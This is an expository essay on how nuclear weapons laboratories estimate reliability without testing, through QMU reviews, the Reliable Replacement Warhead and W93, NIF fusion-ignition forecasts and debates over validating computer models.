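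People who accept the bell curve must still agree on what U stands for. In 2008 the laboratories had no common rule on whether it meant one standard deviation or two. If the engine's 10 units are two standard deviations rather than one, the threshold lies six standard deviations below the nominal spark, and the chance of failure falls from one in 740 to about one in a billion.

A percentage also doesn't show whether doubt comes from variation between devices or from ignorance about something they share. The Council illustrates this with a contrived example about unnamed devices, adapted here to boat engines. Suppose an analysis gives each engine of one type a 90 per cent chance of starting. If the doubt comes from loose manufacturing, nine engines in ten will start, and a boat that has two and needs only one has a 99 per cent chance of getting home. But the engines may be practically identical,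 with all the doubt coming from some poorly known property of the fuel. Then there is a 90 per cent chance that every engine starts and a 10 per cent chance that none does, so a second engine doesn't improve the boat's chances.

For a country with many warheads of the same type, shared ignorance is much worse than random variation. A single full test is also most informative about shared ignorance, just as one engine that starts would show that the fuel is all right. This weakens Miller's argument that the United States never tested any one configuration often enough to draw a statistical conclusion. He is right that measuring random variation takes dozens of tests, but a single test might reveal a mistake common to every warhead of a type, as one did with the B77.

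### How often the experts have been wrong

An assessor can calculate the uncertainty in one part of a system and still be wrong about the whole. Eardley and colleagues recall that NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000. The actual rate was between one and two in 100, and the experts had chosen to ignore risks they knew about.

They propose a crude check on the weapons experts: counting how many of the nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests since 1945 confounded the people who planned them. They guess about 24, or 2 per cent, based on informal conversations at the laboratories. They suggest that a historian who neither designs weapons nor works for NNSA could make a proper count, which the government could publish.

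The reviewers think that 2 per cent probably overstates the risk for the present stockpile, whose designs had more testing and analysis than earlier ones. Some of the old tests also explored conditions that designers knew they didn't understand. But the people behind that record could learn from new test results, which their successors don't have. Two per cent is about fifteen times the 0.13 per cent that the bell curve gives for the engine. When a calculated failure rate is that small, an error in the calculation is more likely than the failure itself. JASON's reviewers considered 2 per cent acceptable for a warhead because the systems that deliver and command it are less certain to work.

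### Three official reviews

JASON's team called QMU "highly promising" but "unfinished". For most of the failure modes the laboratories presented, the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) was between 2 and 10. One component of one warhead had an unsatisfactory ratio, and its designers had introduced a change that would raise it substantially while slightly reducing the margin elsewhere. This is good evidence that the method is useful, because the laboratories had found a weakness and chosen a remedy without a nuclear test, and the other ratios suggested that this was the right place to focus.

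But QMU can rank only the failures that somebody has listed. An engineer who applied it to the Millennium Bridge before it opened could have calculated a large margin for vertical movement and never thought to calculate one for sideways movement.

Eardley and colleagues largely dismiss this worry. They write that people invoke "unknown unknowns" to block every alternative to renewed testing, and that designers now have a qualitative understanding of nearly everything in a nuclear weapon. The bridge is a problem for their argument, because its designers left out an effect that other engineers already knew about. JASON's practical advice is easier to accept. It recommended a formal process for identifying every failure mode, and a searchable database of tests that had gone wrong, for training new designers.

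The reviewers also found much confusion about what QMU was. Scientists disagreed about whether statistics were fundamental to it. Senior designers warned that younger colleagues were coming to rely on simulations and neglect the old test data. Some younger designers feared an endless search for precise answers to badly framed questions. JASON asked the two laboratories for an authoritative definition.

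A year later, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) found that the laboratories were still applying the method differently. Livermore calculated a single ratio for a key failure mode of one warhead. Los Alamos preferred not to, partly because it feared the Defense Department would think the method was more formal than it was. Livermore and Los Alamos said that Sandia didn't need QMU because it could test its non-nuclear components hundreds of times. Sandia replied that it could not afford so many tests, that it had used its own version of QMU for years, and that the other two laboratories had left Sandia out. The 2003 white paper required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly" but never defined the word.

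NNSA defended some of these differences as a strength, since two laboratories that reach the same answer by separate methods check each other's results. That is a fair defense of using different methods, but it doesn't extend to using different definitions, because the laboratories can't check each other's ratios if those ratios measure different things.

GAO also listed four faults in NNSA's management. NNSA had no single plan for the relevant research and no formal requirements for annual technical reviews, and two of its documents gave different target dates, 2010 and 2014. It also had no adequate measure of progress. It had reported that QMU was 10 per cent complete at the end of the 2004 financial year, but its officials could not show how they had arrived at the figure. GAO made five recommendations, including an agreed technical approach for all three laboratories. NNSA accepted the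 need for an agreed approach, but objected that it had already implemented QMU and that GAO had given it too little credit.

According to GAO, NNSA's scientific advisers reported in 2004 that nobody had shown them a method, even in principle, for combining the separate margins into an overall probability that a warhead would work. Livermore and Los Alamos answered that they did not attempt this and only checked that each margin exceeded its uncertainty. The ratios alone cannot give the overall probability, because it also depends on whether the failures are related. If an engine must pass ten gates, each with a 0.13 per cent chance of failure, and the failures are independent, it fails about 1.3 per cent of the time. With the same ten ratios, it fails only 0.13 per cent of the time if a single cause makes all ten gates fail together.

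The National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, the summary of the 2008 review, is the most favourable of the three. It calls QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and urges the laboratories to use it more, but it also makes substantial criticisms. The laboratories had not finished identifying the gates or their margins and uncertainties. Most of their work on uncertainty dealt with imprecise inputs, and much less with physics that the programs represented crudely or left out. They did not separately estimate the errors from dividing a calculation into finite pieces, so they could attribute a mismatch with an experiment to the physics when these errors had caused it.

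The Council also found that the method would continue to depend on expert judgement, especially in estimating uncertainties. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) had already made a similar case at Sandia in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*. They insist that QMU is a methodology and not a set of numbers, and they warn against basing decisions on the ratios alone. A ratio hides the choices that went into its denominator, and relying on it offers "only the illusion of the absence of judgment". This matters for any plan to hand the work to computers, because the judgement the Council had in mind came from people with experience of designs and experiments. Several designers told the Council that such people would become scarcer unless the laboratories had enough projects and experiments to train them on.

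All three reviews are at least eighteen years old, and the laboratories now have far better computers and programs. But they still have no new nuclear tests, so the reviews' points about tails and missing gates probably still apply more than their complaints about planning.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the mid-2000s the government considered extending QMU from maintaining existing warheads to a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would enter service without a nuclear test. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 history, *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, records that Congress started the programme with $9 million that nobody had requested. Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, explained that to meet Cold War requirements "we designed these systems very close to performance cliffs". Small changes were building up in these warheads as engineers replaced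 old parts, and NNSA feared that it would eventually lose confidence in them. A new design could have wider margins from the start.

Critics thought ordinary refurbishment could maintain the existing warheads indefinitely, and that an untested design might make renewed testing more likely. The plutonium study of November 2006 gave them a strong argument. A third group trusted neither approach and wanted to resume tests.

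Widening the margin can lower the ratio. Suppose the engine's designer replaces the 100-unit spark with a new type rated at 130, which doubles the distance to the threshold from 30 units to 60. Nobody has used the new type for long, and it might fall short of its rating by as much as 30 units. JASON's formula then gives a margin of 130 − 30 − 70 = 30 and a ratio of 1, half the earlier ratio. Eardley and colleagues warned in 2005 that steps to increase a margin can also increase the uncertainty, particularly where only a nuclear test could have measured it.

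NNSA seems to have found this persuasive when it chose between competing designs from Livermore and Los Alamos in March 2007. According to the physicist David Hafemeister, it picked Livermore's more cautious design, which was supported by a test, over a more creative one from Los Alamos that was not.

Outside reviewers had doubts even about the cautious choice. In April a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which included three former directors of the weapons laboratories, advised the government to slow down until it knew more about the consequences (Physics Today, *Weapons experts and Congress slow warhead program*). Later that year JASON reported that "certification is not yet assured". Certification is the formal finding that a warhead is fit to enter service.

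NNSA announced JASON's report in a press release titled *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007), which said that the current approach, with enhancements, could determine that the warhead was certifiable without a test. In *JASON Questions RRW*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2007) objected that even a disastrous design would be fine with enough enhancements. The passages of JASON's summary that he reproduces are closer to his reading than to NNSA's title. In them, JASON wrote that the certification plan "needs further development" and asked for more experiments, so that simulations could predict when a device would fail as well as how it would perform. JASON also wanted quantitative measures of how the new design related to the old test data.

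*Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, puts confidence in the existing warheads at 98 or 99 per cent. A replacement in which scientists would happily claim 90 per cent confidence would then be a step backwards, whatever its margins on paper.

### How close is close enough?

*QMU and the RRW Program*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, says that a new design could be certified without a test only if it were sufficiently "close" to designs that the country had already tested. Its makers would have to show that it rested on well-understood principles and resembled successful designs in the ways that mattered. They would then need non-nuclear experiments to fill any remaining gaps. The Council strongly preferred interpolation to extrapolation, so it would have more confidence in a design that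 lay between two successful ones than in one that lay beyond both.

Nobody had an accepted way to measure this closeness. The Council wrote that a quantitative measure was clearly needed but that it had no credible solution. It suggested some standard statistical measures of distance that the laboratories might adapt, and expected expert judgement to remain part of any solution.

Measuring how far a new engine is from a tested one requires deciding which differences count. One new engine might match the tested engine in every dimension but burn a different fuel, while another might be a fifth larger and run in exactly the same way. The direction of a change also matters, because a small change towards a cliff can do more harm than a large change away from it. The reasoning can also become circular. An engineer needs to know whether a new engine is close to the tested ones to decide whether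 to trust the simulation, but may have only the simulation to show where the cliffs are.

The Council suggested two ways to help with this. The laboratories could test any proposed definition of closeness on past cases in which a warhead had behaved unexpectedly and designers had fixed it. A good definition should not class a change that caused a surprise as minor. The laboratories could also design an experiment that the simulation predicts will fail, and see whether it does. With the engine, an engineer would weaken the spark until the simulation predicted a misfire, then turn the key to see whether it happened. A correct prediction of failure is more convincing than another success because it shows that the simulation has the point of failure roughly right.

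The National Research Council described the experimental programme for the replacement warhead as minimal. The plan assumed that nearly everything would go well, and one unexpected result in a major experiment could have delayed the whole project. Planning so few experiments was an odd choice for a programme meant to do without the decisive test, because it had to rely on smaller tests instead.

Congress stopped funding the project before the laboratories could settle the argument. *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a House committee and then the full House voted in June 2007 to remove all the money because they wanted the country to reassess its nuclear strategy first. NNSA had requested $88.8 million for the 2008 financial year and received nothing for the project. The Obama administration cancelled the programme in its budget for 2010.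 The episode therefore doesn't show whether simulation and small experiments could have justified a new design, only that in 2007 they had not yet persuaded the outside scientists who looked at the evidence.

### The W93

The next new American warhead, the W93 for submarine-launched missiles, has had an easier time, partly because officials have said it would use an existing nuclear explosive package. When the Trump administration announced the warhead in February 2020, two senior officials insisted that it would therefore not need a test. Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020) adds that many experts think a warhead with new nuclear components would need a test.

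Later descriptions are a little looser. In a fact sheet, NNSA (2023) wrote that all the key nuclear components would be "based on currently deployed and/or previously tested nuclear designs", and repeated that certification would require no further nuclear testing. The Exchange Monitor (2024), a trade publication, called the W93 an almost clean-sheet design whose nuclear package would derive from one that the country had tested at full yield. Los Alamos National Laboratory mentions previously tested nuclear components with modern manufacturing techniques and advanced materials. These statements may all describe the same plan, but saying that the W93 will use an existing package is a stronger claim than saying that it will have a new one based on an existing design. A new package again raises the problem of closeness. None of these descriptions gives a measure of how close the W93 is to the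 tested design, so outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories have found such a measure or have kept the changes small enough to do without one.

Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) reports that the W93 entered engineering development in 2026, the stage in which the Navy completes the production design. The warhead's non-nuclear parts are a more ordinary engineering problem because engineers can test them in flight. In August, Sandia announced that it had launched a research rocket to collect physical measurements to compare with its simulations. According to *U.S. Navy Advances New W93 Nuclear Warhead for Trident Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (Satam, 2026), the warhead's own first flight test should follow about two years after that launch. In a separate project, Aires Tide, NNSA used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to take a test vehicle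 from design to flight testing faster and at lower cost (NNSA, 2026). In both projects, engineers still planned to check the design in flight.

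## Fusion ignition: a failed prediction in 2012 and a successful one in 2022

The weapons laboratories can no longer check predictions about a whole warhead against a test, but they can check predictions about laser fusion against experiments. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), which Livermore runs mainly for stockpile stewardship, 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser and heat its inner wall until it gives off X-rays. The X-rays crush a tiny capsule of heavy hydrogen. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough for long enough, its nuclei fuse and release energy. The laser pulse lasts about ten billionths of a second and delivers about 2 megajoules (MJ), enough to bring six litres of water to the boil. *Ignition* means that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. Physicists predict the result before a shot and have a first measurement to compare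 with it within hours.

The earliest prediction of the energy needed for ignition was far too low. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist John Nuckolls had the idea of using lasers about sixty years ago and estimated that 1,000 joules would be enough. Ignition took two million. Nuckolls had a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, and Budil remarks that the world "is very simple in 1D", where the capsule is treated as a perfect sphere.

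### The campaign of 2009 to 2012

By the time NIF opened, Livermore had far better simulations. Its first serious attempt at ignition, the National Ignition Campaign, ran from 2009 to September 2012. According to the Livermore physicist Hurricane (2024), the shots of 2010 to 2012 were designed to release more than 1 MJ but produced about 2.5 kJ, 400 times less.

The Department of Energy had been sending in outside reviewers since 2010, and ten of them met in May 2012 for the sixth review. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised their opinions that July for the head of the weapons programme. The campaign measured its progress with a score that combined fusion output with the density of the compressed fuel, scaled so that a 1 MJ shot would score 1. A score of 0.3 to 0.5 would mean that the fuel was heating itself significantly, as fast helium nuclei made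 by fusion deposited their energy in the surrounding fuel and set off more fusion. The best score so far was 0.1. The energy released was much further from its goal than the score was, largely because output climbs steeply once self-heating begins.

The best simulations available had predicted that these designs would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially. The reviewers could not blame the laser, the targets or the measuring instruments, all of which they praised. One thought that no large science facility had ever started up so well. They concluded that the simulations lacked fidelity, and that the gap between calculation and result made them "of limited utility" for choosing the next experiments. Crandall calls this the most important issue to address. A simulation that always overestimates by the same factor can still show which of two designs is better, so one that can't guide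 the choice of experiments has a more serious fault than overestimating consistently.

Part of the problem was the X-rays. To reproduce how capsules actually moved, modellers had to multiply the X-ray energy in their calculations by an arbitrary correction that changed during the shot and reached 60 per cent. Shortly before the review, a better model of one material's behaviour cut the correction to about 20 per cent, which the reviewers still considered a substantial anomaly. Nobody could be sure that the same correction would work for a different shot.

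As a capsule implodes, some of its shell can mix into the fuel and cool it, and beyond a certain point the output drops sharply. The experiments also reached that point under gentler conditions than the simulations had predicted. An assessor using those simulations would have calculated a comfortable margin before the drop when there was none.

None of the reviewers thought ignition likely by the end of 2012, and they were right. Several were optimistic that it would come within a few years, but it did not. Their forecast for 2012 was more accurate than the simulations', and it required only attention to the results of previous shots, not better physics. The reviewers supported the remaining experiments planned for that year. If those brought no substantial progress, they wanted the programme to stop pursuing ignition directly and find out what was wrong with the models.

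### One shot, recalculated

After a shot, physicists can rerun the simulation with the actual laser pulse and target instead of the planned ones. This rules out deviations from the plan as the cause of a bad prediction. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, reports that these detailed reconstructions still overestimated the output of the campaign's shots by factors of 3 to 10. Most of the error was therefore model discrepancy, not uncertainty about what the laser had done.

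In 2015 a Livermore team led by Dan Clark published a new analysis of a shot fired on 21 March 2012, which had compressed its fuel more than any earlier shot. A one-dimensional simulation, in which everything depends only on distance from the centre, gave 125 times the measured output. The best previously published two-dimensional simulation, which allowed only for distortions that were symmetric around an axis, had given 15 times the measured output. The new three-dimensional simulation allowed for distortions of any shape and came within a factor of 1.5.

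The earlier overestimates of 3 to 10 times included high-resolution simulations in three dimensions, so computing power alone does not explain the improvement. The new simulation did better because it also included effects that the old ones had left out or underestimated. The X-rays had pressed on the capsule less evenly than expected, the thin plastic membrane holding the capsule in place had disturbed the implosion more than expected, and in some shots more of the shell had ended up in the hottest part of the fuel. Osolin credits later NIF experiments with identifying all of these effects, which the modellers added only afterwards.

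Once the experiments had pointed to the causes, simulation could estimate the effect of each one separately, as Clark's team did in a 2016 recalculation. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces part of it. For the March 2012 shot, the uneven X-rays alone cut the calculated output about eightfold, the membrane fifteenfold and roughness of the capsule's surface fivefold. Together they cut it thirtyfold in two dimensions and fiftyfold in three, far less than the 600-fold cut expected if the effects simply multiplied. No experiment could have separated them so cleanly, since every real capsule has all the faults at once. For a shot in September 2013, the X-rays cut the output twentyfold and the membrane only fivefold, so a correction based on the first shot would have been wrong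 for the second.

The agreement to within a factor of 1.5 is much weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because Clark's team knew the measured output when it did the calculation, and knew from other experiments which effects to look for. The effects were physical and had independent evidence behind them, so the team was not simply adjusting the simulation until it matched the measurement. But the result gives little idea of how the same simulation would perform on a design with another effect that no experiment had yet revealed.

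### Ten years and more than a hundred shots

NIF first achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, just over ten years after the end of the campaign that was supposed to achieve it. Kustowski and colleagues date the appearance of self-heating to 2013. In late 2020 NIF produced a burning plasma, in which self-heating is the main source of heat. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 MJ, which passed the 2012 goal of 1 MJ but was less than the laser pulse's energy of about 1.9 MJ.

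Roughly 125 full attempts separate the failed prediction from the success, but this is only an estimate. *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning*, a paper from Stony Brook University and Los Alamos, counts over 120 shots with a full layer of fuel in the eight years to about 2019, or about 15 a year. None ignited, and their output was well below what physicists expected. Kustowski and colleagues give a lower rate of about ten a year. The estimate assumes that perhaps 25 of the 120 shots came before the campaign ended, and that the laboratory fired another 30 or so between 2019 and the end of 2022. It leaves out the smaller experiments that measured one effect at a time.

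Better simulation could have saved part of that decade. The engineers had put the membrane there themselves, and a sufficiently fine simulation might have shown in 2011 how much harm it did. Simulation is less likely to have helped with the uneven X-rays, which depend on how laser light interacts with hot gas inside the cylinder. Crandall's reviewers said that the models did not describe this interaction adequately, and more computing would not have fixed that flaw.

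Some of the delay was unrelated to prediction. *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (AIP, 2026), by the fusion physicist John Lindl and his co-authors, attributes ignition to better models and three-dimensional simulations, but also to better instruments, much better capsules and a more energetic laser. People had to learn to make smoother capsules and to protect the laser's glass from its own light. Even an AI that understood the physics perfectly in 2012 would have had to wait for both, unless it could have found a design that worked with the capsules and laser of the time.

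### How the 2022 forecast worked

In September 2022 Livermore began a new series of shots with the laser energy raised from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ. Annie Kritcher's design team used conventional simulations to decide how to use the extra energy. A second team then estimated how likely the modified design was to ignite. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023) explains that this was difficult because there are few shots, the instruments capture only part of what happens, and shots meant to be identical can differ for unknown reasons.

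Livermore had tried several times to repeat its August 2021 shot, and the results showed how serious the last problem was. They varied so much that Kustowski and colleagues describe the design as extremely sensitive. The repeats were disappointing as attempts at ignition, but they gave the forecasters a sample of how much real shots vary, which no simulation could supply.

The team began with about 30,000 simulations of the imploding capsule, each with a different combination of eight uncertain inputs. These inputs describe faults such as lopsided X-rays or shell material in the fuel. The team then trained a neural-network surrogate on the results, because the next step takes about a million evaluations, far too many for the full simulation.

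That step was *Bayesian inference*, a way of working backwards from a result to its likely causes. For each of the 2021 shots, the computer searched for combinations of faults that would have produced the measured output, temperature, shape and timing. Many combinations could explain a single shot, so the method gives a range of them and puts more weight on those that fit better. The team pooled the August shot with its repeats to estimate how large the faults tend to be and how they occur together. Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, described the result to a reporter as a distribution of the things that go wrong at NIF.

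The forecasters then had to apply these results to the new design. They might have only two weeks' notice before a shot, too little time for another 30,000 simulations, so they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used them to retrain the existing surrogate. They then drew combinations of faults from the old shots and fed them to the retrained surrogate. If 502 out of 1,000 draws gave more than 2.05 MJ, the forecast probability of ignition would be 50.2 per cent.

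Simulations were used to work out how faults affect output, including for a design that nobody had fired yet, and experiments were used to estimate the size of the faults. The forecast needed both. In 2012 there were no comparable shots to inform the simulations, and a bell curve drawn through the 2021 results, which Kustowski and colleagues call the naive approach, could not have accounted for the new design. Brian Spears, who led Livermore's work on combining simulation with machine learning, describes a related technique in a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory article (2024). Researchers first train a network on simulations, then retrain part of it on experimental results so that it learns to correct the theory.

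The weak point is the assumption that the old design's faults carry over to the new one. This was fairly safe in December 2022, because the laser energy had risen by only 8 per cent and an earlier shot in the same series had already released more than 1 MJ. In 2009, Livermore was moving up from the Nova laser, which Kustowski and colleagues list at 120 kJ, about a fifteenth of NIF's energy in 2012. The second prediction must have been better partly because the new experiment was closer to earlier ones.

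### Which probability came before the shot

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have published several different probabilities of ignition for the December 2022 shot. The laboratory's 2023 article *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2 per cent for that shot and 17.3 per cent for the August 2021 shot. In November 2023 Kustowski and colleagues gave 48 per cent for the December shot and 7 per cent for the August one. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) puts the December shot above 70 per cent, which Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports as 74 per cent.

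The abstract of the Science paper states that, before the experiment, the team predicted a more than 70 per cent chance of ignition. Statements made nearer the time all put the chance at about 50 per cent. When Livermore announced the result on 13 December 2022, Budil said the forecast had given a better than 50 per cent chance, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. The laboratory's 2023 article describes a forecast of just over 50 per cent, completed in late November and shown to senior managers a few days before the shot. The abstract of a Livermore scientist's seminar, Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, gives the forecast as around 50 per cent a week before the shot.

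Humbird, a co-author of the Science paper, told Gizmodo that changes to the model's physics after the original forecast had raised the figure from 50 to 70 per cent, which seems to explain the difference. If so, the team forecast about 50 per cent and calculated the figure of more than 70 per cent only after the shot. The revised model may well be better, but the people who revised it knew that the shot had ignited. Even completely honest researchers more easily notice faults that made a correct forecast too cautious than faults that made it too bold. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's rule for engine makers, only the 50 per cent would count, because the team gave it before the shot.

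The figures for the August 2021 shot were all calculated after the event. They fell from 17.3 per cent in the first 2023 account to 7 per cent in the second, while the figure for December 2022 hardly changed. The new design therefore looks three times as likely to ignite as the old one in the first account, and seven times as likely in the second. Past shots can't show which is right. One of the team's slides lists four shots of the old design in 2021, none of which ignited. The probability of four failures is 75 per cent if each shot has a 7 per cent chance of igniting, and 47 per cent if each has a 17.3 per cent chance. Since a change in the model can change the calculated probability by 10 or 20 points, the decimal place in 50.2 means very little.

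### What a correct forecast of 50 per cent proves

The December shot released 3.15 MJ. Spears saw the first numbers in an email at about six in the morning and checked the exponent, in case the result was ten times smaller than it looked.

The result favours a forecast of 50 per cent over one of 7 per cent, which assumed the shot was no better than its predecessor, by about seven to one. If the predecessor's chance is put at 17.3 per cent, the ratio is only about three to one. This is fair evidence that the new design was better and that the method correctly predicted the improvement. It is no evidence that the method did better than someone who noticed the extra laser energy and guessed 50 per cent, because that guess gave ignition the same probability.

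A forecaster who had confidently predicted ignition before every shot since 2010 would have looked even better that morning than the successful 2022 prediction did, so a success means little without the failures around it. The 2012 simulations came very close to predicting ignition this indiscriminately.

Predicting the energy output is a stricter test than predicting whether ignition would occur. A 50.2 per cent chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ puts the forecast's median at about 2.05 MJ, and the actual result was about 50 per cent higher. That error is modest compared with the one in 2012. Livermore's 2023 article also gives a projected output of two to three times the August 2021 record, or 2.7 to 4 MJ, and the result falls well within that range. The two figures are consistent only if the projection refers to something other than the median, perhaps the forecast's most likely value.

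The forecast did not replace any experiments either, because Kritcher's team had already chosen the design and the laboratory was about to fire it. Spears compares the forecast to a green light on a dashboard, which suggests that it gave the team confidence rather than changing its plans. Forecasts will reduce the number of experiments when they lead a laboratory to cancel a shot or to build one design instead of another. Humbird cautioned at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

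### The shots since

Livermore did apply the method to later shots. An abstract for the workshop where Kustowski spoke, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2023), says that these shots "begin to form a validation set". Kustowski's slides make the stronger claim that later shots of the 2.05 MJ design validated the predictions. They compare the results with a band covering the most probable half of the forecast. If the forecast is accurate, about half the shots should fall outside this band, so a few results inside it are encouraging but can't show that the band has the right width.

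Kustowski and colleagues also used the method to compare three untested designs, which is the use that could save the most time. They gave the first an 83 per cent chance of ignition, with an even chance that its output would lie between 2.8 and 7.3 MJ. The second had a 93 per cent chance of ignition and an even chance of producing 6.0 to 9.9 MJ, and the third had a 74 per cent chance of ignition and an even chance of producing 1.9 to 8.6 MJ. A laboratory that trusted these numbers would build the second and skip the others. Checking them would be slow, because even ten shots of a design, roughly a year's supply, might not distinguish the worst of the three from the best. A design with a true 74 per cent chance of ignition would still have about a 22 per cent chance of igniting at least nine times in ten shots.

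The shots themselves have gone well. IFPiLM's *Igniting the future*, from a Polish fusion institute, lists eight ignitions up to April 2025:

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Fusion energy ÷ laser energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
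| November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Los Alamos National Laboratory reports another ignition in June 2025, using a modified cylinder that lets some of the X-rays escape for use in other experiments.

The last two rows of the table come from the same design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes the April shot as a retest of the February one and attributes the 72 per cent increase to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. No simulation of the design alone could have predicted both results. A forecaster would have needed to know how good each target was and how accurately the laser would fire, or to give a range wide enough to include both results.

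A list of successes is also weak evidence of how good the forecasts were, because it leaves out the shots that failed. Nine ignitions in about two and a half years is a success rate of roughly one in three if NIF makes ten full attempts a year, as Kustowski and colleagues say, and one in seven if it makes the "couple dozen" that Humbird mentioned to Gizmodo. Not all of these shots were meant to reach the highest output. To judge the method, an outsider would need every shot's result and a forecast dated before the shot was fired. Livermore's reports on the later shots mostly give only the results, including its 2026 annual report and *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026). In the latter, a deputy director of the laboratory mentions using AI to optimise shots but gives no record of how well it has predicted them. The evidence for the forecasts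 is therefore still one well-documented success and some favourable comparisons from 2023.

Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, expects an upgrade to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 MJ in 2032, if it is funded, and to produce shots yielding more than 30 MJ. Lindl gives the same figure. This public prediction, made years in advance, is a harder test than the prediction of December 2022. It requires three and a half times the record output from 18 per cent more laser energy than NIF's previous maximum, whereas the December 2022 shot produced 2.3 times the earlier record from 8 per cent more.

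In February 2026, however, NIF's director, Brunton, told users that debris had damaged the laser's optics and that the facility had temporarily cut its maximum energy to 1.9 MJ, less than the December 2022 shot had used. He blamed delays in maintenance funding. Engineers understood the damage and had shown they could fix it. They were halfway through refurbishing the 32 worst beamlines and hoped to return to 2.05 MJ from the summer. They expected refurbishing the other 160 to take the next few years.

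## Why a simulation that fits past data can fail on a new case

Long before the ignition failure of 2012, earth scientists argued about how far to trust a simulation that agrees with past data. The US government wanted to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and had to show that water would not carry the waste away over thousands of years. No experiment lasts that long, so the case depended on computer models. Agencies wanted these models "validated", which the Department of Energy took to mean that they reflect how the real world behaves.

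Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Engineers such as Oberkampf and Trucano define validation more modestly, as measuring a model's accuracy for a stated use, and they routinely do it.

### The dispute over validation

Part of the difficulty is that the inputs are hard to measure. A groundwater model divides the rock into blocks that may be kilometres across, and requires an estimate of how easily water passes through each one. Hydrologists measure this on a much smaller scale and in only a few places. Oreskes and colleagues point out that drilling enough holes to fill the gaps might change the flow, and that complete knowledge would require mining out the whole region.

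Different models can produce the same output. Suppose a modeller assumes twice the true rainfall and rock twice as permeable as it really is. In a simple steady model the two errors cancel, and the calculated water levels match the measurements in every well. But the water in the model, along with any waste dissolved in it, moves twice as fast as it should. Oreskes and colleagues warn that modellers often cannot tell when errors have cancelled this way.

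They also describe how hydrologists commonly tested their models, by calibrating on half of the data and comparing the model with the other half. The comparison usually went badly, so the modeller adjusted the inputs again, and the test became more calibration.

A 1992 review covered five groundwater models that had matched past data and that hydrologists had then checked against later events. None had predicted those events accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the site or failed to foresee a change in conditions, and several had calibrated their models on records too short to show the site's natural variation. Five is a small sample, and people may be more inclined to revisit a model they already doubt.

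The engineers' definition avoids much of this criticism. An engineer who predicts twenty tests and is never wrong by more than 5 per cent has learned something useful, even if two errors in the program cancel each other out. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, which is strictly false but accurate enough for designing bridges. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) are confident about checking that a program solves its equations, but they call validation the major bottleneck.

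Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply. They ask who decides what accuracy is acceptable, and note that a model adequate for meeting a regulation is no help if the regulation is inadequate. These are fair points, though mostly about regulators. Some of the dispute is also about the word "validation". Rykiel (1996) found that writers on ecological models variously called validation essential, possible and impossible.

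Oreskes and colleagues show that a good fit doesn't prove that a model has the right causes. But they accept that this argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, so a regulator can't use it to decide which of two models to distrust. The engineers show that a model can be useful without being true, but they measure its accuracy only under the conditions of their tests. If the stated use lies outside those conditions, nobody has measured the model's accuracy for that use. The engineer then needs some reason beyond a good fit to believe that the model has the right causes.

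### A machine with friction

Statisticians have a formula that makes the problem easier to see. It comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, and in simplified form it is

$$\text{measurement} = \text{simulation}(x, \theta) + \text{discrepancy}(x) + \text{noise}$$

Here x stands for the conditions an experimenter can set, such as temperature, and θ for the uncertain inputs calibration adjusts. The discrepancy is the simulation error that remains even when θ has its true value, and it can vary with x. Noise is random error in the measurement.

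Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, use the formula on a deliberately trivial example. Someone puts an amount of effort x into a machine and gets an amount of work out. The simulation leaves out friction, so the work is simply θx. In reality friction wastes a growing share of the effort, and the work is

$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20}$$

The true value of θ is 0.65, the machine's efficiency when the effort is very small and friction hardly matters.

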